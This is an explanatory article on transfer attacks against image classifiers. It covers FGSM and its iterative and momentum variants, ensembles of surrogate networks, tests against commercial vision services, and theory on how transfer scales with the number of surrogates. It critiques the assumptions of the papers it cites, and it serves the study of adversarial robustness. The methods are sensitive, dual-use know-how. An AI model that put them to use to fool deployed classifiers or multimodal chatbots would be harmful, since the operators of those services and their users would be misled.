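# Training adversarial examples on several networks so that they fool an unknown one

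## What is a transfer attack, and what does the attacker know?

An adversarial example is an input to a neural network, usually a picture, that someone has altered slightly so that the network misreads it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Finding one is easiest with access to the network itself, because the attacker can use its parameters to work out which small changes would do the most damage. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks that access, so they build the example on one or more networks of their own, called surrogates, and then present it to a different network, the victim. The example transfers if it fools the victim too.

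*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks. In one test on small networks that classify handwritten digits, 26.2% of the images altered to fool one network also fooled another with different layer sizes. When the second network had the same layer sizes as the first but was trained on a separate half of the training images, the figure was 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength.

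Attackers often use several surrogates and compute a single objective, called an ensemble loss, from all of them, but the mechanics are easier to follow with one surrogate.

### Losses, budgets and success rates

A classifier is a network that takes an input and picks one label from a fixed list. In much of this research the list is the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network first computes a raw score for every label, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the network's answer. To measure how wrong that answer is, developers use the cross-entropy loss, which for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is

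$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

or minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If that probability is close to 1, the loss is close to 0; if it drops to 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this loss. An attack turns the same machinery around: the parameters stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

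Without a limit on changes to the image, the attack would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. Most transfer work uses an $L_\infty$ bound, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 16/255, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used budgets of at most 16 in most of its experiments because people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all.

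In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) hypothesized that small changes to an input can fool deep networks because the networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for many small changes to add up to a large one. A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 inputs, so the sum can grow a lot even when $\epsilon$ is tiny.

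An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, and a targeted attack seeks one that the attacker chose in advance. The difference matters on ImageNet, which has many closely related categories. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that an untargeted attack there may only make a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that achieve their aim on a given network. For untargeted attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer methods, defines it as the fraction of altered images that the network mislabels. This includes images the victim would have mislabeled without the attack, unless the tester removes them beforehand. Some papers instead report the victim's accuracy after the attack, where a lower number means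 a more successful attack.

### Building the example from the gradient

The basic tool is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Computing it exactly requires the network's parameters, which the attacker doesn't have for the target, so they use a surrogate network to which they have full access.

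Goodfellow and colleagues used it in the simplest possible way, in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

The sign of the gradient determines whether each pixel value goes up or down, and the gradient's size is discarded. The attack then changes every value by $\epsilon$, the full budget, in a single step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that this attack was designed for speed rather than to find the best available perturbation.

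Kurakin and colleagues broke the single step into many small ones. This is the iterated form (I-FGSM), which starts from $x_0 = x$:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\big\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient is recomputed at each $x_t$, so the direction of the steps can change with the slope of the loss surface. Clip moves any value outside the budget, or outside the 0 to 255 range, to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for that label falls.

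The third form adds momentum, a standard trick from the training of networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced it as MI-FGSM and won both the untargeted and the targeted attack competition at that year's NIPS machine-learning conference with attacks of this type:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

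The vector $g$ is a running total of past gradients and starts at zero. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of that total carries over to the next step; at $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts every step on the same scale, because raw gradients vary a lot in size from one step to the next. The second equation is the I-FGSM update with the running total in place of the latest gradient. A direction that persists over many steps therefore affects the update much more than one that appears in a single step. MI-FGSM is still the default starting point for many newer methods in the 2026 benchmark.

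### Levels of access

An attacker's options depend on their access to the victim network. With full access (the white-box setting), they have its parameters and can apply the formulas above to it directly. With access to scores, they can submit inputs and read the logits or probabilities, which is enough to estimate a gradient by making small changes to an input and recording how the scores change. With access to labels only, they must search using much coarser feedback. With no access, they can only use a transfer attack.

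Query attacks work well, but they can take so many queries that the operator of a service could notice. *PRADA* (2018), a paper on detecting attackers who steal models by querying them, reports that one common score-based method needs several thousand queries per adversarial example on handwritten digits and several hundred on traffic signs. In a hybrid attack, which Dong and colleagues set aside as impractical for large datasets, the attacker queries the victim many times, trains a surrogate on the answers, and then builds adversarial examples on the surrogate. The last stage is a transfer attack, but the attack as a whole still requires queries.

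Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, call the strictest case the "zero-knowledge, zero-access setting". The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or parameters and never sees its outputs. We shorten the name to "zero-knowledge setting", which is unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography.

The attacker knows slightly more than "zero" suggests. Miller and Vosoughi require that the attacker can train a surrogate on a "compatible dataset", and in their main experiments the surrogates and victims are trained on the same one, CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They therefore share the training data, the list of labels and the image size of 32 by 32 pixels. The architectures also come from a common pool of five, though most pairings use two different architectures. Experiments on ImageNet are generally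 no stricter; *PRADA* notes that authors typically demonstrate transfer there in a setting that lets the attacker use the victim's own training data. The attacker also knows the correct label of the starting picture, but this is harmless, since any attacker needs a picture to alter.

How much does the shared data matter? The early digit experiments suggest that it can matter a good deal, given the fall from 26.2% to 5.9%, though those were tiny networks and the two figures also differ in the victim's layer sizes. Several papers have since tried to take this help away, and they do not all mean the same thing by "no-box", the label that most of them use:

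- *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) forbids queries, but the attacker still knows a class of models to which the victim belongs and has data similar to the victim's training set.
- *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) forbids queries and large-scale training of surrogates too, and reports results sometimes on a par with those of attackers who have more access.
- *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) withholds the victim's training data and leaves the attacker a limited number of images that the victim would probably label correctly.

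The last of these limits the number of images because an attacker with as many similar images as the victim's developers had could train a model much like the victim's, which would make the ban on the original data pointless. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, therefore sorts attacks without access to the victim's model by how much the attacker's data overlaps with the victim's. It is worth checking this overlap before comparing results from two papers that both claim a query-free attack.

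Tuning an attack's parameters on the victim also breaks the zero-knowledge setting, though less visibly. These parameters include the step size, the number of steps, the decay factor and the choice of surrogates. Suppose a researcher tries twenty step sizes, measures each on the victim and reports the best. The attack used no gradients from the victim, but the researcher chose the step size using the victim's answers, which a real attacker in the zero-knowledge setting could not do. A definition can fail to rule this out. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for instance, rules out queries to the victim "during attack generation", but tuning happens before that.

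Miller and Vosoughi handle one such choice carefully. Their method builds examples on a surrogate that has not finished training, so the attacker must choose when to stop training it. The best stopping point was the same for all their victims under every attack but one, and they concluded that an attacker could find it by testing on other networks. They are less careful about the step size and the number of steps, which they set by a grid search for the strongest transfer. If that search included the victims, the resulting figures are somewhat optimistic. Tuning on a held-out network, which is neither a surrogate nor the final victim, avoids this bias.

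The same reasoning applies to methods that need only a few queries. An attacker who prepares ten candidates on surrogates, submits them all and keeps whichever one works has used the labels the target returned. That may be a realistic attack, and often a stronger one, but it belongs to a different setting, so its success rate is not comparable.

### Overfitting to one surrogate

Victims differ from surrogates in design and training. The two main families of image model are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and builds its answer from local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them at once. Some victims have also undergone adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label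 them correctly.

An adversarial example built on one surrogate tends to exploit that network's peculiarities, so it may work less well on others. Wang and colleagues built untargeted examples on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and measured the following success rates (in per cent) on it and three other networks. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional, and ViT is a vision transformer.

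| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM fools its surrogate almost every time but fails on the transformer more than nine times in ten. The cruder FGSM fools its surrogate only half the time, yet it fools all three victims more often than I-FGSM does. Dong and colleagues found the same ordering in 2017 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a 152-layer ResNet as the victim. FGSM succeeded 25.3% of the time, I-FGSM 16.2% and MI-FGSM 35.6%.

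According to the paper, the single large step "underfits" because it relies on the loss surface being roughly flat over the whole distance, which it often isn't. The iterated attack climbs greedily to a nearby peak of the surrogate's loss, but another network's surface is slightly different and may have no peak there. Momentum helps the attack get past small peaks, and on the convolutional victims the gain over I-FGSM is large. On ViT, about six in seven examples still fail.

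The attacker cannot tell from results on the surrogate how well an attack will transfer. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM succeed 99.6% and 99.9% of the time on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but on ViT and Inception-v3 one succeeds about twice as often as the other.

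## Does fooling several networks at once help to fool another one?

An attack on one surrogate tends to overfit to it, so an obvious remedy is to attack several at once. A change that exploits a quirk of one network then gains little, because it may not affect the others. Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed this method in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (2016, presented at ICLR 2017) and tested it on ImageNet. They hypothesized that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. Ensembles are still common in transfer attacks, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) justifies them with much the same assumption.

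### The objective

Suppose the attacker has $k$ surrogates and wants a victim to answer with the target label $y^*$. Write $p_i(y^* \mid x)$ for the probability that surrogate $i$ assigns to that label. The attack looks for the image that minimizes

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \, p_i(y^* \mid x^{adv})\Big) + \lambda \, d(x, x^{adv}).$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one, and the experiments used equal weights. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the target label, computed from the surrogates' average probability instead of a single network's. In the second term, $d$ is the distortion and $\lambda$ is its weight. Liu and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change, which is the square root of the mean squared change in pixel values. For an untargeted attack, the first term becomes minus the logarithm of one minus the average probability of the correct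 label, so it falls as that probability falls.

Because the attack averages the networks' probabilities before taking the logarithm, it can reach a low loss without fooling every surrogate. If three networks give the target label a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is about 0.68 and the loss is only 0.39. Averaging the four separate losses instead would penalize the failure to fool the fourth network much more.

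The procedure differs slightly from the formula. At each of 100 steps, Liu and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimizer for training networks, to compute a separate update for each surrogate, then added the sum of the updates to the image. Adam rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients, so a resistant surrogate with small gradients probably has more influence than it would under the formula. The distortion penalty also matters less than it appears to. With a small learning rate, which makes Adam's steps small, the attack found examples close to the original image even without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$). The learning rate largely determined how much the image changed, and there was no fixed perturbation budget.

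### Five networks, each held out in turn

The experiment used five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Liu and colleagues picked 100 images that all five classified correctly, so any later mistake was due to the alteration. They chose by hand a target label for each image that was far in meaning from the true one. They held out each network in turn, built adversarial examples using the other four, and tested them on the one left out.

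Targeted attacks on a single surrogate hardly transferred. With a distortion of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, at most 4% of the examples built on one network got their target label from another. Liu and colleagues also ran the single-surrogate attack at a distortion of about 31, and the highest rate was still only 5%. The larger distortion of the four-surrogate examples, about 30, therefore probably explains little of any improvement.

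The table compares the four-surrogate attack with the best single surrogate for each victim. The targeted columns show the percentage of examples that the victim gave the target label, so higher is better for the attacker. The untargeted columns show the percentage of images the victim still classified correctly, so lower is better.

| Held-out network | Targeted, best single surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates | Untargeted, best single surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates |
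|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5 | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 2 | 43 | 13 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 46 | 17 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 24 | 19 | 6 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

The gain in the targeted columns is large for every held-out network except GoogLeNet, where the rate rises from 1% to 11%. In many of the failures, the target label was still among the held-out network's five most probable labels. Counting the successes as well, it was in the top five for 86% to 88% of the images on the ResNets, 51% on VGG-16 and 32% on GoogLeNet. The highest top-five rate for a single surrogate at similar distortion was 10%.

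The four-surrogate attack succeeded less often on its own surrogates than a single-surrogate attack does. When GoogLeNet was one of the four, it gave the target label for only 63% to 77% of the images, while VGG-16 did so for 97% to 99%. Liu and colleagues noted that the objective does not require any individual network to give the target label.

For untargeted attacks, the paper's summary overstates the ensemble's advantage. It reports that networks under attack kept an accuracy of at least 12% when the examples were built on a single surrogate, and at most 6% when they were built on four. But in the paper's own results, GoogLeNet classified only 5% of the examples built on VGG-16 correctly, the same as with four surrogates. In that case the ensemble improved only the distortion, which fell from about 22.5 to 17.4. The other four victims classified far fewer examples correctly with the ensemble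 than with any single surrogate, and the distortion was also lower.

Whether a change of this size fools the networks depends a great deal on its direction. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise with a distortion of about 19, slightly more than the untargeted ensemble examples had. The networks still classified 78% to 90% of the noisy images correctly.

With several surrogates, it also helps to search iteratively. Liu and colleagues also tried two single-step attacks, FGSM and a variant that steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. With one surrogate, the variant transferred about as well as the 100-step attack, and FGSM did somewhat worse. With four surrogates and the same distortion of about 17, the held-out networks' accuracy was 19% to 26% under the single-step attacks and 0% to 6% under the 100-step attack. Single-step targeted attacks on four surrogates almost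 never worked, even on the surrogates themselves. Plausibly, extra steps on one network partly exploit its peculiarities, which is harder to do when the attack must fool four networks at once.

### A commercial classifier

The five networks share a training set and a list of labels. To test a victim that did not share them, Liu and colleagues submitted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image classification service. They did not know its training data or type of model, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They built all the examples beforehand, without using any answers from the service.

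Most of the untargeted examples fooled Clarifai, whether they came from VGG-16 alone or from the ensemble of all the networks except ResNet-152. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 76% of the ensemble's targeted examples and 57% of VGG-16's. Its labels were close to the target for 18% of the ensemble's targeted examples and 2% of VGG-16's. For example, it labelled a picture of a broom, altered so that networks would classify it as a jacamar (a tropical bird), "feather", "beautiful", "bird", "leaf" and "flora".

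Someone had to decide what counts as close, and the paper calls its measure subjective. For example, a picture of a dog with the target "fly" came back as "graphic", "shape", "insect", "artistic" and "image", and judges might disagree about whether that is close enough. The comparison also favours the ensemble, because its targeted examples had a distortion of about 31, compared with about 24 for those from VGG-16. The extra distortion could explain part of the difference between 57% and 76%. It is less likely to explain the difference between 18% and 2%, since more distortion did so little for targeted single-surrogate attacks on the five networks.

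Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, later tested commercial services more systematically, though with only one surrogate at a time. They sent altered images to services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they listed by hand, in advance, which of a service's labels would count as a match. They applied the same lists to every image and ignored labels that the service returned with low confidence. Averaged over their settings with ResNet surrogates, the services misclassified between 6% (Alibaba) and 23% (Google) of the examples.

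Mao and colleagues found that between 3% and 10% of the examples got the same wrong label as on the surrogate. They compare this with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that targeted examples almost never transfer, but the two measures differ. Mao and colleagues count untargeted examples, whose "target" was whatever label the surrogate gave, and cases where the service also returned the correct label. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose targets far from the true label. Mao and colleagues' study gives a better idea of how often single-surrogate attacks fool a real service, but it doesn't test whether an ensemble would do better.

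### Large distortions and related networks

The distortions are large by the standards of later work, where the common budget of 16/255 limits the root mean square change to at most 16. The untargeted ensemble examples exceed that limit on average, at about 17, and the targeted ones reach nearly twice the limit. Single-surrogate examples with distortions below 2 barely transferred, since the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate after seeing this, so their choice was partly based on results from the same five networks, which the zero-knowledge setting rules out.

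Three of the five networks are ResNets, which differ mainly in depth. When one of them was the victim, the other two were among the surrogates, and the targeted rates were 38% to 46%. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet better represent an unknown architecture, and their rates were 24% and 11%. All five networks are convolutional, so the experiment provides no evidence about vision transformers, which came later.

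Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue in *On Success and Simplicity* that ensembles of similar architectures are an easy test that can make comparisons between attacks misleading. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) followed their harder design, which holds out each of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 in turn, and found that targeted attacks using plain cross-entropy transferred weakly.

Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that the single-surrogate figures of 2016 were too low. They found that simple attacks achieve much better targeted transfer when they run for more steps, randomly resize and pad the image at each step, and raise the target's logit directly instead of minimizing cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the target's probability, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls as $p$ approaches 1 on the surrogate.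 Liu and colleagues stopped after 100 steps because the loss had converged, but transfer may still have been improving. Some of the gap between 5% and 46% may therefore come from a weak single-surrogate attack.

With 100 images, sampling error alone gives GoogLeNet's 11% a 95% range of roughly 6% to 19%. The sample is large enough to show that four surrogates beat one in this experiment, but too small to rank victims whose rates are close, such as the three ResNets. Liu and colleagues only compared using one surrogate with using four, so they couldn't separate the effect of adding networks from the effect of adding different kinds of network.

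### Gradients and decision boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to different networks learning similar weights. If this held on ImageNet, the gradients of different networks should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was between 0.01 and 0.04 for every pair of networks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) later reported similarly small values, 0.016 and 0.002, between surrogate and victim networks.

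Two gradients with a cosine of 0.02 are nearly perpendicular but may still share some structure, since two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. This comparison is rough because neighbouring pixels are not independent. On the much smaller task of telling handwritten eights from nines, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were better aligned.

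The ImageNet results only partly fit that pattern. The ResNets have the highest cosines with one another and were the easiest to push towards a target label. GoogLeNet has the lowest cosines and was the hardest to push towards a target label, but it was the most easily fooled of the five networks in the untargeted tests with a single surrogate.

An attacker can still target several networks at once when their gradients are perpendicular. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) points out that the attacker can step along the average of the gradients, though this requires a larger perturbation. If $k$ gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a short step along their average raises each network's loss by only $1/\sqrt{k}$ as much as a step of the same length along that network's own gradient, or half as much with four surrogates. Liu and colleagues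 suggest that this kind of reduction is why their single-step ensemble attacks did poorly.

By the same reasoning, the attack should have almost no effect on a fifth network whose gradient is nearly perpendicular to all four. But the gradient describes a network's behavior only close to the original image, and these attacks move far from it. Liu and colleagues therefore mapped the networks' labels further out. They altered one photograph of an anemone fish by varying amounts in two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. Each combination of the two amounts is a point on a plane, and they recorded each network's label at every point.

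On this plane, the decision boundaries, the lines where a network's answer changes from correct to wrong, lay close together for all five networks. Each network's boundary was also nearer to the original image along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A large enough step along that gradient therefore leaves the correct region of all five, even though their gradients at the original image point in very different directions. Only VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong answers inside its correct region. An attack that stops in such a hole fools VGG-16 with little distortion but doesn't fool the other networks.

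A step in a single direction will usually miss the label the attacker wants, because no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane. Liu and colleagues drew a second plane for the same photograph, along the direction that the targeted attack had found using every network except ResNet-101. The regions where the four surrogates gave the target label overlapped well, and ResNet-101 had a much smaller region with nearly the same centre. An image near the middle of the surrogates' shared region can therefore fool ResNet-101 too, but one that only just crosses their boundaries probably won't.

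Both maps show a single photograph. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured boundaries over whole test sets, though on the easier tasks of recognizing handwritten digits and detecting Android malware. They compared a neural network with two simpler kinds of classifier. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input, in both random and adversarial directions. For two neural networks on the digits, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the victim's boundary was on average 0.32 from the surrogate's.

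## Why would an example that fools many networks fool a new one?

Researchers often explain ensemble transfer by comparing it to ordinary training. Developers train a network on a sample of pictures and hope that it will also handle pictures outside the sample. In the attack, the surrogates serve as the training data and the victim as the test data. The attacker adjusts the perturbation's pixels, whereas a developer would adjust the network's parameters. A perturbation can overfit to one surrogate, and using more surrogates should reduce this, just as more training data usually reduces overfitting in a network.

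*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this analogy to Dong and colleagues' paper on momentum and notes that it has inspired many attacks since. Attackers who resize or shift the image at every step, for instance, borrow data augmentation, which developers use to stop networks from memorizing their training pictures. The analogy is imperfect, because a developer usually has many thousands of training pictures, while an attacker has a handful of networks and, for a colour picture 224 pixels on a side, 150,528 values to adjust. The perturbation budget helps a little by keeping each value within a narrow range.

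A simple model shows how averaging could help. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all networks and a part specific to that network, which is independent of the other networks' specific parts. When an attacker averages several gradients, the shared part remains and the specific parts partly cancel. Suppose also that the cosine between any two networks' gradients is 0.02, which is within the range the 2016 experiment measured on ImageNet. The average of four surrogates' gradients then has a cosine of about 0.04 with a new network's gradient, and the average of 64 has a cosine of about 0.11. No ensemble can exceed 0.14, because no surrogate can predict the part specific to the new network. The model only covers a small step away from the original image, but it shares two important features with the formal results, which are that more networks help and that there is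 a limit to how much they help.

### A theorem for very large ensembles

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, turned the analogy into a theorem. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues of 2016.) They consider a targeted attack with target label $y^*$ and define two losses,

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[\ell(f(x), y^*)\big], \qquad \hat L_T(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell(f_i(x), y^*).$$

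Let $L(x)$ be the average loss of an image $x$ over the whole population of networks that the victim might come from. The attacker wants $x^*$, the image within the budget that minimizes $L$, but can only compute $\hat x$, the image within the budget that minimizes the average loss over the $T$ surrogates they hold. The excess loss, $L(\hat x) - L(x^*)$, is the additional loss from using a sample of networks instead of the population.

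The theorem assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from one distribution and that $\hat x$ approaches $x^*$ as $T$ grows. It then gives the distribution of the error in the limit:

$$\sqrt{T}\,(\hat x - x^*) \to \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; H^{-1} C H^{-1}\big).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of $L$ at $x^*$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves. $C$ is the covariance of the networks' gradients at $x^*$, which measures how much the gradients vary between networks. The distance between $\hat x$ and $x^*$ therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the excess loss like $1/T$, so using four times as many surrogates halves the distance and quarters the excess loss.

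The proof follows a standard argument about statistical estimates. The population's average gradient is zero at $x^*$, so any gradient of the surrogates' average loss there is sampling noise, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ by the central limit theorem. The surrogates' minimum lies where the curvature of the loss cancels this noise, so its distance from $x^*$ is roughly the noise divided by the curvature. Near $x^*$, the population's average loss rises with the square of the distance, so the excess loss at the surrogates' minimum shrinks like $1/T$.

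### Sixty-four networks and 150,528 pixel values

For cross-entropy, *Scaling Laws* also estimates the size of the excess loss as about $D/(2T)$, where $D$ is the number of input values and $T$ is the number of networks. This formula gives no useful prediction for any ensemble built so far. The paper's largest ensemble of image classifiers had 64 networks. With $D = 150{,}528$ and $T = 64$, the formula gives an excess loss of 1,176. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 labels has a cross-entropy of only 6.9, and the losses in the paper's experiments usually fall between 0 and 10. An attacker would need about 75,000 independent networks to bring the predicted excess down to 1.

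The factor $D$ depends on a step that the paper asserts without deriving it, namely that $C = H$ for cross-entropy. In ordinary statistics this equality holds when the data come from the distribution that the statistician is fitting. Here the data are networks, and the image doesn't define a probability distribution from which anyone draws networks. Writing $p$ for a network's probability of the target label and differentiating $-\log p$ twice gives

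$$H = C - \mathbb{E}_f\left[\frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}\right]$$

at a point where the average gradient is zero, and nothing forces the last term to vanish. Without the equality, the average excess loss in the limit is $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)/(2T)$. That could be far below $D/(2T)$ if the networks disagree only along directions in which the loss curves steeply. The figure of 1,176 therefore counts against the constant in the formula and leaves the $1/T$ rate standing.

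The rate also describes only the limit $T \to \infty$. The theorem doesn't specify how large $T$ must be before the rate is accurate, and 64 networks are very few compared with 150,528 input dimensions. Many convolutional networks are built from piecewise-linear units. At almost any image, the cross-entropy of such a network with 1,000 labels curves in at most 999 directions. The average loss of 64 such networks curves in at most 63,936, so it has no curvature in most directions, and the proof divides by that curvature.

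### When the budget binds

The definitions of $x^*$ and $\hat x$ keep both images within the perturbation budget, but the proof sets both gradients to zero, which is only valid if the best image lies strictly inside the limit, and it usually doesn't. In *Scaling Laws*, attacks on commercial chatbots that accept images worked far more often with a budget of 16/255 than with 8/255, so the smaller budget was evidently limiting them.

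Suppose an image has one pixel, $x$, the loss is $(x-5)^2$, and the budget keeps $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The lowest permitted loss is at $x=1$, where the gradient is $-8$, not 0. If the attacker estimates the loss from a few surrogates and gets $(x-4)^2$ or $(x-7)^2$ instead, the best permitted value is still 1, so the sampling noise doesn't change the attacker's choice.

The limit therefore makes the attack more stable than the theorem implies for pixels where the networks broadly agree on the direction of change. Pixels that end up inside the limit still behave roughly as in the proof, and those on which the networks are almost evenly split can flip from one limit to the other. Violating the assumption may well help the attacker, but the theorem no longer gives the rate.

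### Independent draws

The independence assumption also fails, as *Scaling Laws* concedes. Its networks are public models pretrained on ImageNet, and it describes the theorems as "a sign of convergence" and not directly related to its measurements. The 64 surrogates include eight RegNets, seven VGGs, six EfficientNets and five ResNets. Networks from one family share a design and usually a training set, so a second VGG adds less information than the theorem assumes.

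The victims weren't drawn from the same population either. The team chose Swin Transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts because their architectures differed from the surrogates'. That improved the experiment but made the theorem less applicable to it. In the experiment, success grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, a pattern that the theorem doesn't predict.

### A bound for finite ensembles

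Yao and colleagues derived a bound that holds for any number of surrogates, including dependent ones. They study untargeted attacks, where a high loss means success. Their transferability error (TE) is the average loss that the best possible example would cause across the population of networks, minus the average loss that the attacker's example causes.

The argument begins simply. On the surrogates, the attacker's example does at least as well as the best possible one, since the attacker optimized it for exactly those networks. It can fall behind on the population only if the surrogates' average loss misrepresents the population's, either for the attacker's example or for the best one. The transferability error is therefore at most twice the largest difference between the two averages over all inputs. Bounding that difference gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

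$$\mathrm{TE} \;\le\; 4\,\mathcal{R}_T + \sqrt{\frac{18\,\gamma\,\beta^2}{T}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest value the loss can take, $\alpha$ is a constant above 1 that the analyst may choose, and $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The terms that matter to an attacker are $\mathcal{R}_T$ and $H_\alpha$.

$\mathcal{R}_T$ adapts Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of overfitting. Each surrogate is randomly given a plus or minus sign, and the attacker looks for an input with a high loss on the plus networks and a low loss on the minus networks. $\mathcal{R}_T$ measures how well the best input separates the two groups in this way, averaged over the random signs. If a suitable input exists for almost any pattern of signs, an attacker can fit the quirks of any group of networks, so fooling the surrogates is little evidence that an example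 will fool a new network. For plain fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that $\mathcal{R}_T$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, and that the constant grows with the size of the weights. The term therefore predicts better transfer from more surrogates and, where overfitting is a problem, from simpler ones.

The Hellinger integral $H_\alpha$ compares the joint distribution of the surrogates' parameters with the one they would have if the surrogates were independent. It equals 1 for independent surrogates and is larger for dependent ones, so ten near-copies of one network should help less than ten unrelated ones. In a worked example, Yao and colleagues hold some of the surrogates fixed and let the rest vary freely. Their bound on the second term shrinks to zero only if the fixed share of the ensemble falls as the ensemble grows.

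Like the previous formula, this bound is vacuous at realistic sizes, though by a much smaller margin. With 64 independent surrogate networks, a loss between 0 and 1, $\alpha = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root alone is 1.63, but the transferability error cannot exceed 1. Excluding the $\mathcal{R}_T$ term, the bound drops below 1 at 171 networks and reaches 0.1 at about 17,000.

### Two meanings of diversity

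Attackers widely believe that varied surrogates transfer better than similar ones, and $H_\alpha$ supports them. Yao and colleagues also offer a second argument, which is weaker. For the squared loss, with $f$ a network's output on the adversarial example, $\bar f$ the average output over the population and $y$ the correct label, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = (\bar f - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

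They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. A higher loss means a smaller transferability error, so they conclude that attackers should choose strong, diverse surrogates.

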